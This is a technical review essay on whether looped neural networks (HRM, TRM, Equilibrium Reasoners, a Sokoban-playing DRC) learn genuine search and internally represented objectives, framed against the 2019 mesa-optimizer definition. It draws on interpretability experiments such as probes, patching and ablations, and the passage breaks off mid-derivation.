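In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers on a generalization of prefix sums. The input is a sequence of elements from a mathematical group, such as the 24 ways of rearranging four objects. For every position i, the network must output the product of the first i elements, which in this example is the single rearrangement that results from performing the first i rearrangements in order.

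In theory, this can be done in several ways. For some groups, a shortcut gives every answer in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. For any group, a parallel scan needs only about log₂ n rounds for a sequence of n elements. Each position first combines its element with its left neighbour's, then combines the result with the one two places to the left, then four places, and so on, so five rounds cover 32 elements.

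The trained networks did neither. In every network that learned the task, the correctly solved part of the sequence began at the left and grew by a constant number of positions, v, with each loop. Zhang and colleagues call its moving edge a computation frontier. The speed depended on how the network had been trained. If n_tr is the length of the training sequences and T_tr is the number of loops allowed for them, then

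v ≈ n_tr / T_tr

Training produced a frontier that moved just fast enough to finish in time. On rearrangements of four objects, its median speed was 0.51 positions per loop when training allowed two loops per element, 1.00 with one loop, 2.00 with half a loop, and 4.00 with a quarter of a loop. Across 23 models, speed rose as the speed required to the power 0.98 ± 0.04, where an exponent of 1 would mean that doubling the required speed doubles the actual speed.

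The relation has exceptions at both slow and fast speeds. On strings of bits, where combining two elements is very easy, the frontier never moved more slowly than 1 to 1.5 positions per loop, however many loops training allowed. On a group of 60 elements, it reached only about 2.5 when training required 4. Zhang and colleagues also describe the relation as an empirical regularity, because they did not check whether faster solutions were available and equally easy to learn.

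To identify the method, they measured when each part of the answer settles. For position i in a sequence of length n, the convergence time is

τ(n, i) = the first loop from which the decoded answer at i has its final value and keeps it

They compute this only for sequences the network solves, then look at how the largest τ grows with n. It stays flat for a shortcut, grows like log n for a parallel scan and in proportion to n for a serial method. A frontier with v = 2 settles position 20 after about 10 loops, a whole sequence of 32 after about 16 and one of 64 after about 32. As a check, they revealed the input to some networks one element per loop, which rules out a faster method. The measure then rose by exactly one loop per extra element, as expected.

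An answer might be decodable at a position without affecting later computation, so Zhang and colleagues ran a patching test. They overwrote the state at one position after one loop, let the remaining loops run, and recorded which answers changed. In the 72 combinations of position and loop they tried, the resulting error never spread to earlier positions. It spread to later positions unless the frontier had already passed them. The boundary between affected and unaffected later positions moved along the sequence at the speed v that they had measured separately.

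The steps construct the answer rather than search among candidates. The network computes each new product from the finished part of the sequence and the next element, and there is no sign that it produces rival products for a position. In most of the networks examined, an error written into the finished part stayed there. One network did repair such errors within a loop, but a repair can consist of computing the same product again, without comparing the two values. The running time is also consistent with construction. Dividing the length of the sequence by v gives a stopping time that scores nearly as well as the best one found by trying them all, and this stopping time doesn't depend on which elements the sequence contains.

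The networks also learned a frontier when they had enough loops for a parallel scan, which is faster. One training schedule allowed log₂ n + 3 loops, rounded up, which is eight loops for 32 elements. The frontier's speed was about 2, and the networks failed on the late positions. Running them for 16 loops raised their average accuracy on sequences of 32 from 69 to 97 per cent, but it fell to 78 per cent at 48 loops.

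Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 2021 prefix-sum data. Of four networks trained with one loop per bit, two extended their frontier from 32 bits to 128 with almost no errors, and none reached 256. Bansal and colleagues' convolutional networks solve 512 bits. The restriction to neighbouring positions forces a frontier on convolutional networks, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it also protects the frontier from interference by distant parts of the string.

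### Why the end of a run reveals so little

Some common ways of studying a looped network would not have revealed the frontier. One is to skip a loop and check whether the answer stays the same. Others compare the states, attention patterns or Jacobians of successive loops to check whether the network is repeating one operation.

Zhang and colleagues prove that such tests give no information about the algorithm when applied after the state has converged. At a fixed point, every later state is identical, so skipping a loop changes nothing, and anything computed from those states is identical too. The result holds approximately for states that have nearly converged, if the update map brings nearby states closer together. For example, a Sudoku solver that uses trial and error and one that follows rules look the same once both have stopped at the right grid.

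They demonstrated the problem on 64 looped networks that were all perfectly accurate at the training lengths. On longer inputs, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. But skipping a loop didn't change any correct answers in the 50 networks that had enough solved examples to test, and the similarity measures had little or no relation to how well a network generalized.

Daulbaev and colleagues measured eigenvalues near the stopping point of FPRM. These eigenvalues can rule out plain gradient descent, but they can't show whether FPRM tried other grids before reaching that point. Evidence about search has to come from earlier in the run, while the answer is still changing.

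### Following a path one hop at a time

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) studied the early part of the run on a different task. The network's input is 16 nodes joined in a single cycle, with the links listed in shuffled order, and it must output the node that lies H hops from a given start. The loss does not score the nodes in between, but the experimenters know what they are, so they looked for each one in the latent state using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a node's identity from the activations.

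In a four-layer block looped eight times, the nodes became readable in order along the path. Networks with four loops fitted several hops into a single loop. With 16 loops for an eight-hop path, two of the three networks examined advanced by about one hop per loop and finished by the twelfth. The third reached the right answer although most of the intermediate nodes never became readable, so either it used another method or the probes missed them.

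Sesodia and colleagues then copied the relevant part of the state from a run on the same cycle with a different starting node. The receiving network finished the other run's path and gave that run's answer. This happened every time in two networks when the copying took place after the second loop, and in another when it took place after the sixth. So the state holds a current position on the path, and the network continues from it. The result was less clear when the copied state came from a different cycle, as only one network in five combined the two paths in the expected way.

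Because the 16 nodes form a cycle, going 12 hops forward leads to the same node as going four hops backward. A process that compared routes by length would take the shorter one, but Sesodia and colleagues found that a network with 16 loops made all 12 forward hops in turn. Training did not reward the network for saving steps, but the result fits a network that extends one path without comparing it with others.

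In both the path task and the group task, each step fully determines the next, so there are no candidates to choose between. The two studies show that training finds a constructive method when one is enough, in networks of at most about 26 million parameters. They don't show what training finds for puzzles in which the next step is not obvious.

### Several options on the board

Mazes and chess puzzles do offer choices. In the chess example that Schwarzschild and colleagues decoded, the network's output was uniform across the board for the first 14 iterations. At the fifteenth, it gave weight to several squares a rook could move to, and to a queen move that would give check. Over the next iterations, the weight shifted to the rook and then to one destination for it. Their maze network also showed two routes leaving the start before it settled on one.

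These examples do have several candidates, one of which ends up as the answer, but the pictures don't show how that happens. Mazes can be solved by a well-known method called dead-end filling, which blocks off any open cell with only one open neighbour, unless it is the start or the goal, and repeats until no such cell remains. The training mazes have only one route between any two points, so only the correct path is left open. Halfway through, a picture of this process would also show several routes leaving the start, and later only one. But each cell just counts its open neighbours, and nothing compares one route with another. A trained network may be doing something similar. In the chess example, the spread of weight could simply mean that the network has not yet worked out the answer, much as a weather forecast can give weight to both rain and sun without any search.

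### Plateaus and leaps in HRM

On hard Sudoku puzzles, the trajectories look much more like trial and error. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, followed HRM's latent state as it worked on Sudoku-Extreme. They count each full pass through HRM's fast and slow modules as one step and call it a segment.

On a single puzzle, the error drops quickly at first, stays level for many segments, and then either remains there or falls to zero almost at once. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly from segment to segment, as it would if each segment improved the answer a little, but this smoothness comes from averaging sudden drops that occur at different times.

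Ren and Liu projected the trajectories onto the two directions in which the states varied most, and distinguished four types:

- In a trivial success, the state reaches the correct solution within the first few segments.
- In a non-trivial success, it lingers near one place for many segments, then leaps away and solves the puzzle almost immediately.
- In a trivial failure, it wanders or oscillates without settling, and the error stays high.
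- In a non-trivial failure, it converges to a spurious fixed point and stays there.

To see what holds the state back, they took a puzzle of the non-trivial success type and started HRM from many different states around the point where it had paused and the point where it had finished. Both points attracted nearby states, with a sharp boundary between the two regions. HRM solved the puzzle in one or two segments when it started on the side nearer the correct solution, but on the other side it got stuck for a widely varying number of segments, and sometimes for good. Results on mazes were similar, though with fewer misleading attractors.

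This behaviour explains the word "guessing" in the paper's title. Most segments in a long run make no real progress, and HRM could have solved the puzzle in very few segments if it had started in the right region. It settles on the first fixed point it reaches, right or wrong, and the authors write that it "does not really strategize its search in the latent space". They add that repeated attempts help HRM a great deal, as they help a person who is guessing, but should matter less to someone who works through a problem systematically.

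Guessing can be part of a search. Someone who guesses a combination, tries it on the lock and guesses again is searching, though inefficiently. Whether HRM searches in this way depends on whether a test of the current grid affects what it does next.

HRM's dynamics could produce the leap in a non-trivial success without HRM searching among candidates or detecting its mistake. Its updates contain no randomness, and a deterministic process cannot leave a true attractor once it is inside the region that leads there. A state that lingers and then escapes must have been passing slowly through a place that pulls it in from most directions but has a way out, and where it enters determines when it leaves. The way out might exist because training taught HRM to detect bad grids, or it might be an accident of the shape of the update map, and the trajectory would look the same in both cases.

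The explicit test in HRM's halting head has little influence on which grid the model outputs, although one could describe HRM as a search that generates grids until one passes. Ren and Liu found that once HRM had solved a Sudoku-Extreme test puzzle, further segments did not change the answer, so stopping early only saved time. Shakhvalieva and colleagues switched off early stopping for their main results, and their model still solved 98.4 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme.

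Ren and Liu also tested HRM on very easy puzzles, made by blanking out one row or one cell of a complete Sudoku grid. HRM reached the right answer and stayed there only about 75 per cent of the time. Often it found the solution and then moved away from it, and in some cases it never found the solution, even with only one cell missing. A process that tried the nine possible digits and kept the one that broke no rules would almost never fail here.

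Ren and Liu attribute the failures to training only on very hard puzzles. When they added copies of the training puzzles with some of the blanks filled in, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared and accuracy on hard ones rose from 55.0 to 59.9 per cent. So the original HRM had no general method of testing digits against the rules. The retrained version may have acquired one, or it may only have learned to leave nearly finished grids unchanged.

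### What retries add

If HRM often fails because it starts in the wrong region, starting it somewhere else should help. Ren and Liu found that random changes to the latent state mostly disrupted it, so they varied the runs indirectly. They relabelled the digits, for instance by swapping every 3 with every 7, which gives an equivalent puzzle that HRM processes as a new one. Nine relabelled versions of each puzzle were enough for a large gain. They also used ten copies of the network saved at different points in the second half of training. In each case they discarded the runs that the halting head had not stopped within the limit and took a majority vote among the rest.

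| Retries | Original training | Simplified puzzles added to training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Saved copies of the network | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled digits | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

Retries alone therefore raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0 to 85.4 per cent. Reaching 96.9 per cent also required the change in training.

This larger procedure is a search, because it produces many candidate grids, the halting head and the vote evaluate them, and the result depends on the evaluation. But Ren and Liu wrote the code that relabels the puzzles, runs the copies and counts the votes. HRM's learned contribution to the selection is the halting head's evaluation of each run. No run receives information about the others, so HRM does the same thing in each run as it would if that were the only run.

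### Equilibrium Reasoners and their restarts

Huang and colleagues built retries into the design from the beginning. The random starting states of Equilibrium Reasoners teach the update map to reach the solution from many directions. Each step also includes slight damping along with the noise:

z(t+1) = z(t) + 0.95 (f(z(t), x) − z(t)) + 0.01 ε(t)

where ε(t) is a fresh random vector. The noise is meant to shake the state out of shallow traps.

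Training uses at most 16 iterations, each equivalent to 42 layers, but accuracy keeps rising well beyond that. On Sudoku-Extreme, a single run solves 86.4 per cent of puzzles with 16 iterations and 93.0 per cent with 64. On a sample of 2,048 puzzles, slightly harder than the full set, one run of 1,024 iterations solved 96.1 per cent. The headline result of 99.8 per cent used 64 iterations for each of 128 random starts.

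To explain why restarts help, Huang and colleagues mapped where 512 random starts ended up on each of 256 puzzles. On some puzzles, no start led to the right answer, so neither longer runs nor more of them would help. On others, correct and spurious attractors coexisted, or the correct one drew in only a small region, so a new start could succeed where an earlier one had failed. On the rest, nearly every start led to the solution. If one start in twenty succeeds and the starts are independent, all 128 of a puzzle's starts will fail on only about one puzzle in 700. Restarts began to help only after about four iterations, presumably because no run has settled before then.

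Something still has to choose among the 128 answers. Huang and colleagues compared a majority vote with a rule that picks the run with the smallest average residual over the last three iterations. For Equilibrium Reasoners, the residual rule needs fewer restarts and reaches higher accuracy than voting, but for an ordinary TRM it can do worse.

The description of inference as adaptive search fits restarts followed by selection well. Code outside the network draws the starting states and uses the residual to select one of the results. The residual comes from the learned update map, so training has shaped the evaluation, although designers decided how to use it.

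It is harder to justify describing a single run as a search among candidates, yet a single run already solves 93.0 per cent of the puzzles. Other looped networks do as well or better without restarts. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.2 per cent for FPRM, which follows a single trajectory. Shakhvalieva and colleagues report 98.4 per cent for a model that runs its full allowance of steps, with no mention of restarts. If looped networks search, most of the searching must happen inside one trajectory.

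Adding noise to a single run does not make it a search. Simulated annealing, a standard search method, makes a random change, scores the result, and uses the score to decide whether to keep the change. An Equilibrium Reasoner makes random changes and keeps all of them. The update map then computes the next state from the current one, regardless of how the current one was reached.

FPRM comes closer to search in one respect, because its steps depend on an evaluation, the residual. When the residual has not shrunk for a set number of steps, the program takes smaller steps by mixing more of the old state into the new one. But Movahedi and colleagues wrote this rule, and it changes only how far the state moves, not the direction.

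The most suggestive evidence from within a run comes from Huang and colleagues, who decoded a TRM trajectory into a full grid after each of 32 iterations. Many cells were right early on, but the network kept changing both correct and incorrect ones. One cell switched repeatedly between 2 and 6, with a single 3 at the eighth iteration, before the grid settled into a consistent solution. They call this "erase then retry". Unlike the frontier, where finished positions stay finished, this process produces the succession of candidates that a search requires.

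Changes in the decoded digit between steps still don't show that an evaluation caused them. A process that spirals towards its fixed point overshoots repeatedly, and a decoder that must output one digit would report those swings as changes in the answer. A group of cells that influence one another can also pass through several combinations before they settle, with each cell responding only to the others.

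Most puzzles finish quickly and a few take very long, although every grid has 81 cells. With a learned halting head, an Equilibrium Reasoner that was allowed 1,024 iterations used 58.7 on average, and its accuracy fell only from 96.1 to 95.3 per cent. One would expect this variation from a search, whereas the frontier's finishing time follows from the length of the input. But deduction without trial and error could also produce the variation, because long chains of deductions take longer than short ones.

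The network probably does not backtrack the way a conventional program would. The difficulty ratings in Sudoku-Extreme measure how much backtracking such a program needs. Huang and colleagues found that their model solved some puzzles with extremely high ratings and failed on some with lower ones.

### One candidate at a time

A defender of the search interpretation can reply that a search doesn't need to hold several candidates at once. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer, though it holds only one point at a time. It compares the small moves available from that point without trying them. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change with each move, and gradient descent steps in the direction in which the loss falls fastest.

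The reply is correct. On Sudoku, HRM, TRM and Equilibrium Reasoners all carry a complete grid from step to step and revise it, as a local search would. Local searches often get stuck at solutions that no small change improves, and the usual remedy is to restart from somewhere else. Plateaus, spurious fixed points and large gains from retries are therefore what one would expect if each run were a descent. Ren and Liu's evidence of guessing counts against careful planning, but not against this simpler kind of search.

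If we accept the reply that the alternatives may be implicit, however, a trajectory is no longer enough to establish that they exist. The prefix-sum rule also revises one complete string until no errors remain, but it doesn't evaluate anything. In a descent, by contrast, the next move depends on a score. Ren and Liu suggest that HRM might be implicitly lowering a count of broken Sudoku rules, but they consider it premature to say that HRM runs an optimization algorithm on that count.

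A patching experiment could test whether the network's updates depend on an evaluation of the current grid. If part of the latent state records how good the grid is, an experimenter could copy that part from a run with a bad grid into a run with a good one, leaving the grid itself unchanged. A searching network should then start to revise cells that were already right. A network that only applies local rules would have no such part to copy.

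## Whether an objective is represented inside the network

Whether any part of the latent state records how good the current grid is matters for the second requirement of the 2019 definition, an "explicitly represented" objective. That phrase could mean at least three things:

- A built-in score. The architecture computes a number that ranks states, as the Energy-Based Reasoner does with its energy.
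- A learned score. Training has produced an internal variable that tracks how good the current answer is. An experimenter can decode it, and changing it changes the updates.
- An implicit preference. Nothing inside the network ranks answers, but the updates lead to some answers rather than others.

The prefix-sum rule has only an implicit preference, for the correct string.

Hubinger and colleagues exclude implicit preferences. They describe the mesa-objective as the one "actively being used by the mesa-optimizer in its optimization algorithm", and contrast it with the behavioural objective, which even a brick has. They accept a built-in score as explicit, since they count TreeQN, an agent whose designers gave it a tree search, as an optimizer by design. But they add that programmers don't specify a mesa-objective directly, and that it may copy the base objective imperfectly because the model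 has to represent it internally. This suggests that a mesa-optimizer's score is learned.

The text doesn't specify what form the score must take. Requiring a single stored number would be too strict, because a program can descend an energy function by computing only its slopes, without computing the energy itself. A learned score could consist of slopes or comparisons spread over many activations, as long as they help determine which answer the network produces. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

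### A conflict count for Sudoku

For a completed Sudoku grid ŷ, the count of broken rules that Ren and Liu think HRM might be lowering is

E(ŷ) = Σ_u Σ_d max(0, count(d, u) − 1)

where u runs over the 27 rows, columns and boxes, d runs over the digits 1 to 9, and count(d, u) is the number of times d appears in u. The row 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 8 contributes 1, because the digit 8 appears once too often. The missing 9 adds nothing further. A row with three 8s would contribute 2. If a single cell of a solved grid is wrong, its digit repeats one in the same row, one in the same column and one in the same box, so E is 3.

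This count has local minima, which are wrong grids that no small change improves. Swapping two digits that share a row and a box in a solved grid leaves every row and box complete but creates a repeat in each of two columns, so E is 2. Changing any single cell then creates a repeat in its row and another in its box, and removes at most one from its column, so E rises to at least 3. Correcting the two swapped cells one at a time takes E from 2 to 3 and then to 0.

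Ren and Liu found a similar barrier in HRM. They chose a puzzle on which the latent state stays near a wrong attractor for a while, then jumps to the right one. They decoded grids from points on a plane through both attractors and computed E for each grid. The wrong attractor looks like a shallow local minimum. E rises slightly along the straight line from the wrong attractor to the right one, then drops to zero.

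A process that lowers E could get stuck this way, but the barrier might exist even if HRM doesn't work by lowering E. Training pushes HRM towards consistent grids, so a wrong grid it settles on will probably have few conflicts, and states halfway between two nearly consistent grids will probably decode to a mixture with more conflicts. A minimum on a two-dimensional plane also may not be a minimum in the full latent space. E counts conflicts in a decoded grid, so it takes only whole-number values and is flat almost everywhere in the latent space. HRM would need a smoother version of E to have a slope to follow.

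Ren and Liu call it premature to say that HRM optimizes E. They add that describing HRM as performing gradient descent on its training loss would make no sense, since it never receives the correct answers.

E also can't capture the whole task, because it is zero for every legal grid, including one that overwrites the puzzle's clues. Nothing in HRM's architecture prevents it from changing the clues, and Ren and Liu report that it sometimes does. A network that minimized E alone could output the same legal grid for every puzzle. Adding the number of overwritten clues to E would fix this, because only the puzzle's unique solution would then score zero. So if HRM has a learned score that fits its task, the score must depend on the clues as well as on the grid.

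### Looking for the score in HRM's activations

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, looked for such information directly. They trained linear probes on the publicly released HRM to predict, for each cell, whether its digit broke the row, column or box rule. At the final step, the probes were right about 88 per cent of the time for all three rules, using the state of HRM's slow module. Other probes predicted whether each cell was correct, with 82.5 per cent accuracy. (When one answer to a yes-or-no question is much commoner than the other, a probe can score well by mostly guessing it, so these figures are hard to judge on their own.)

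They then tested whether HRM uses the information. A linear probe reads the state along one direction, given by a unit vector w, so they removed the part of the state that lies along w:

z ← z − (z · w)w

When Rodrigues and Kang removed that direction, HRM's answers changed very little, and no more than when they removed random directions. If the updates depended on that direction, the answers should have got noticeably worse. The result was the same on mazes, where probes predicted with 95.7 per cent accuracy whether the current path validly joined the start to the goal.

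Larger interventions on the slow module's state did affect the answer. Zeroing it at every step cut cell accuracy on Sudoku by 19.3 percentage points. Replacing it with the state from another puzzle shifted the answer towards that puzzle's constraints and changed some of the given digits. This state therefore carries the developing solution. Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as performing "constraint-aware iterative refinement", but their evidence for this awareness comes largely from probes whose directions had no special influence.

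They also used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into a large dictionary of features that are rarely active at the same time. On Sudoku, deleting the 50 most active features lowered cell accuracy by 3.6 points, and deleting 50 random ones by 3.4. A version of HRM trained with full backpropagation through its steps was far more sensitive, losing about 29.6 points, but again it made no difference which 50 features they deleted.

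These results are evidence against HRM having a compact learned score that a linear probe could find. HRM could still have a distributed score, because it may hold the same information along other directions, in which case removing one copy would have little effect. The experiment also deleted information about violations but didn't add false information. A network whose activations falsely indicated that a correct column was full of repeats might behave quite differently from one with slightly less information about columns.

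### Halting heads score states

The halting heads of HRM and TRM produce learned scores that are easy to find, because designers trained the heads to evaluate the current answer. HRM's head computes two numbers from the slow module's state, one for halting and one for continuing, while TRM's head computes only one. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that training moves on from a puzzle once the output of TRM's head is above zero, but that at test time the network runs all its segments regardless of that output.

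Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, show that the output of TRM's halting head distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones well. On 100 pencil puzzles of various types, its average output rose along with the share of correct cells in runs that ended in the right answer, and stayed mostly flat in the others. By the end, it was around +6 for correct answers and −6 for incorrect ones, equivalent to probabilities of about 99.8 and 0.2 per cent.

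They ran TRM many times on each puzzle, adding random noise to the latent state at every step, and kept the answer with the highest halting score. This raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 87.3 to 98.75 per cent. On a mixed set of pencil puzzles, choosing among 100 noisy runs by halting score gave 94.6 per cent, against 86.2 per cent for a majority vote. The halting score can thus identify a correct answer that only a few runs reach. It was less reliable on mazes. At least one run matched the reference solution for 95.7 per cent of mazes, but the highest-scoring run did so for only 84.5 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for a vote.

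Strong noise could also make the head less reliable on Sudoku. With 25 runs per puzzle, the accuracy of selecting an answer by halting score fell from 98.5 per cent at low noise to 80.0 per cent at the highest level tested. Nearly every puzzle still had a correct answer among its runs, so the head must have scored some wrong answers higher than correct ones.

The halting head therefore produces an explicit, learned and imperfect score. But nothing feeds the score back into the loop, and Sghaier and colleagues had to add code to select answers with it. The update map could still be using the same information, because the score is a linear function of a state that the map also takes as input.

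Failed runs suggest that the halting score has little effect on the updates. Their states move around within a bounded region for the whole run while the score stays negative. If a low score triggered a thorough revision, the states should leave that region. A local search could still get stuck there, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

The loop can also work without a halting head. In *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator*, Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) trained a TRM-type network without one. It learned more slowly but reached about the same final accuracy on Sudoku. They also changed the training targets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the head.

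### Recursion as policy improvement

The title of that paper suggests a different kind of hidden evaluation. In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and an action's advantage is how much more reward it brings than the policy's average. Multiplying each action's probability by an increasing function of its advantage, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to one, gives a new policy that earns at least as much reward on average, which is called policy improvement.

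Asadulaev and colleagues apply the idea to a single TRM step. Decoding the answer state before the step gives one set of probabilities, π̂(a), for instance over the digits that might go in a cell. Decoding it afterwards gives another, π⁺(a). They define the advantage-like signal as the logarithm of the ratio:

A(a) = log π⁺(a) − log π̂(a)

Suppose a step changes the probabilities of 5, 8 and 9 in some cell from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Then A is 1.10 for 5, −0.92 for 8 and −0.41 for 9. Multiplying the old probabilities by the exponential of A gives the new ones, as in policy improvement.

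But it would do so for any two sets of nonzero probabilities, since A is defined as whatever turns one into the other. If the correct digit is 8, the step has made the answer worse, and A still favours 5. The policy improvement theorem requires an advantage derived from the reward, but A is derived from the step itself.

To connect the two, Asadulaev and colleagues interpret π⁺ as the probabilities one would assign given that the chosen action is good. They point out that the latent update takes the puzzle as input again, which explains how a step could improve the answer but not why it must do so.

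They do derive a condition for when a step helps. Let π_w be a blend of the two policies, proportional to π̂ raised to the power 1 − w times π⁺ raised to the power w, so that w = 0 gives the old policy and w = 1 the new one. Relying more on the step, by increasing w, lowers the loss exactly when

A(correct answer) > average of A under π_w

This test is meaningful because a step can fail it. But applying it requires the correct answer, which the network doesn't have, and the result shows only whether the step helped, not how the network computed it. A probabilistic version of the prefix-sum rule would pass whenever it corrected a bit, even if it evaluated nothing internally.

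The formalism therefore describes TRM's steps without showing that they contain an objective. Asadulaev and colleagues say that they are not trying to interpret the latent representation, and they leave open whether training aligns A with success at the task. To encourage that alignment, they then changed the training so that each step had its own target, a copy of the solution with fewer corrupted entries than the previous step's target. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids, this doubled the accuracy of a 0.8-million-parameter network from 12 to 24 per cent. The policy-improvement view is evidently useful for designing training, but that success isn't evidence of a score inside the original TRM.

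### A Sokoban player whose plans can be read

The best candidate for a learned score comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network, a type called DRC, applies the same three layers three times before each move and carries its state over to the next move. Showing it the opening position several times before its first move gives it extra steps and raises its success rate by 4.7 per cent, although nobody trained it to reach a fixed point.

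It learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which means it received rewards but no built-in simulator of the game. The reward was 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, with a penalty of 0.1 for every move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict which way the network would next push a box off each square. These predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and altering them inside the network changed what it did. Bush and colleagues hold that planning also requires evaluating plans by their predicted consequences. Their evidence that the network does this was qualitative. In one example, the network began with an appealing route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one.

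In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a separate group (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) could predict box movements up to 50 moves ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. They looked for a value for each plan but did not find one, and concluded with low confidence that the network did not generate several plans and select the best.

Members of the same group then studied the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) and found that the plan can be read without a probe. The network's state has 96 channels, each with one activation per square of the board. In 59 of these, called path channels, a high activation on a square means that a box or the player will move in a certain direction from there. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per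 cent. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent.

The network extends its plan using small blocks of weights called plan-extension kernels. If the channel for "push right" is active on one square, a kernel activates it on the next square to the right. Other kernels work backwards from the targets, and weaker ones allow turns. Where a route meets a wall, the activation becomes negative, and the same kernels erase the route by carrying the negative value back along it. If two routes for the same box remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other, and only the stronger route stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

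This is much closer to search than anything found so far in the Sudoku networks. The network holds alternative routes at the same time, and a known mechanism eliminates all but one. All five independently trained networks had path channels, plan-extension kernels and some form of this competition between routes.

### Why its discoverers call it a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations in the path channels act like a value function, which estimates how good each action is in each situation. Targets produce positive activation and obstacles produce negative activation, the kernels spread both along the routes, and the competition favours the higher value. Since training produced this mechanism, they conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one.

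They also report that the path channels don't match the training reward. The reward penalizes every move, so a value function that copied it would value a long route less than a short one, but the path channels don't register length this way. The network usually takes the shorter route because the kernels extend all routes at about the same speed, so the shorter one tends to connect the box to the target first and then suppresses the others.

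To show this, they built a level with two routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, and encoded most of both in the network's starting state. When each route was two squares from completion, the longer one had the stronger activation once complete, and the network chose it. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. The choice depended on how the plans developed rather than on their total length.

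The network's objective of finding short routes is therefore implicit. Its dynamics lead to short routes, but it stores no route length or score that could be read. If the network had no other objective, the 2019 definition would exclude it, as it excludes the bottle cap.

The preference for routes that reach a target without hitting a wall more plausibly counts as an objective represented inside the network. Information about an obstacle at one end of a route reaches the other end and changes which candidate route survives. The routes compete on activation strength, which could serve as a mesa-objective and which an experimenter can read and change.

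But the same activation also represents the plan. A strong activation for "push right" means both that the network is likely to push right and, on this interpretation, that pushing right is good. For a plan's strength to count as its score, it has to carry information about the plan's quality. Otherwise, any network in which alternatives suppress one another would have an objective. In this network, the strength carries that information only in part. For example, built-in differences between the directions help to break ties, and small changes to an obstacle can alter the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The evaluation is also spread over individual squares, which may explain why the 2024 study found no value for whole plans.

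The Sokoban network is the strongest example of learned optimization considered here, and its objective is partly explicit. That doesn't show that HRM or TRM has such an objective, because those networks learned from completed grids, and because Sokoban routes divide into local moves that convolutional kernels can pass from square to square.

### Changing the score

Being able to read a variable from a network does not show that the network uses it as an objective. The decisive experiment is to find the candidate score, change what it favours, and check whether the network's answers become good by the new standard. This should happen if the network is optimizing that score, because merely damaging the network would make its answers worse.

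Taufeeque and colleagues came close to this when they reversed the sign of the negative activations that walls produce. In one level, the network stopped abandoning a blocked route and planned a path straight through the wall. They repeated the test on many levels, in cases where a planned move had faded from the plan just after a negative value appeared next to it. Reversing the sign kept the move in the plan 85 per cent of the time in the channels for moves further in the future, and 49 per cent of the time in the channels for imminent moves.

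So the plan follows the altered signal, but it is less clear that the signal is part of an objective. A negative value on a wall could mean that going there is bad or only that it is impossible, and the paper uses it as evidence both for a value function and for a learned model of the game's rules. In the altered run, the network still headed for the target, but by an impossible route. This looks more like a false belief about the wall than a new goal.

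Sudoku would allow a cleaner test, because its rules appear nowhere in the input. Suppose researchers found a learned score in HRM and could adjust how much weight it gave to repeats in columns. They could then give HRM a puzzle with contradictory clues, so that every grid that respects the clues breaks some rule. Raising that weight should move the conflicts into rows and boxes, and lowering it should move them back into columns. Disabling the column rule would be less informative, since a solver that follows fixed rules would also produce column repeats if it lost the rule for columns.

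The edit would have to be made while the grid was still changing, and compared with random edits of the same size. It would probably have to act on many directions at once, since Rodrigues and Kang achieved little by removing single directions. If the conflicts then moved as predicted across many puzzles, HRM would be trading one violation against another according to an internal standard, which the prefix-sum rule cannot do.

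## Whether the optimizer was learned or built in

In the Sokoban network, training produced both the routes and the competition that eliminates all but one of them. Some looped networks search because their designers wrote a search into the architecture. They meet the first requirement of the 2019 definition and arguably the second, but not the third, which is that training must have found the optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues predicted when training would find one, and several of their predictions imply that this is more likely in recurrent networks.

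### Why training might produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options, so choosing one option out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. They suppose that performing a task well takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these bits by tuning the network's weights, or the trained network can supply them by searching when it is run on a particular problem.

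In tic-tac-toe, a few tuned rules give perfect play, so a network that searches would do no better in training than one that follows those rules. Chess and Go have too many positions for this approach. The best programs for those games in 2019 relied on tree search written by their designers. Hubinger and colleagues think an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something similar.

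They express the trade-off in a toy model. Suppose that training has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of problem, and that producing a network able to search with x bits of power costs f(x) of them. Training spends the remaining P − f(x) bits on tuning and has to divide them among the N kinds. The search can apply all of its x bits to whichever problem comes up. The best amount of search is therefore

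x* = argmax over x of (P − f(x))/N + x, where f(x) cannot exceed P

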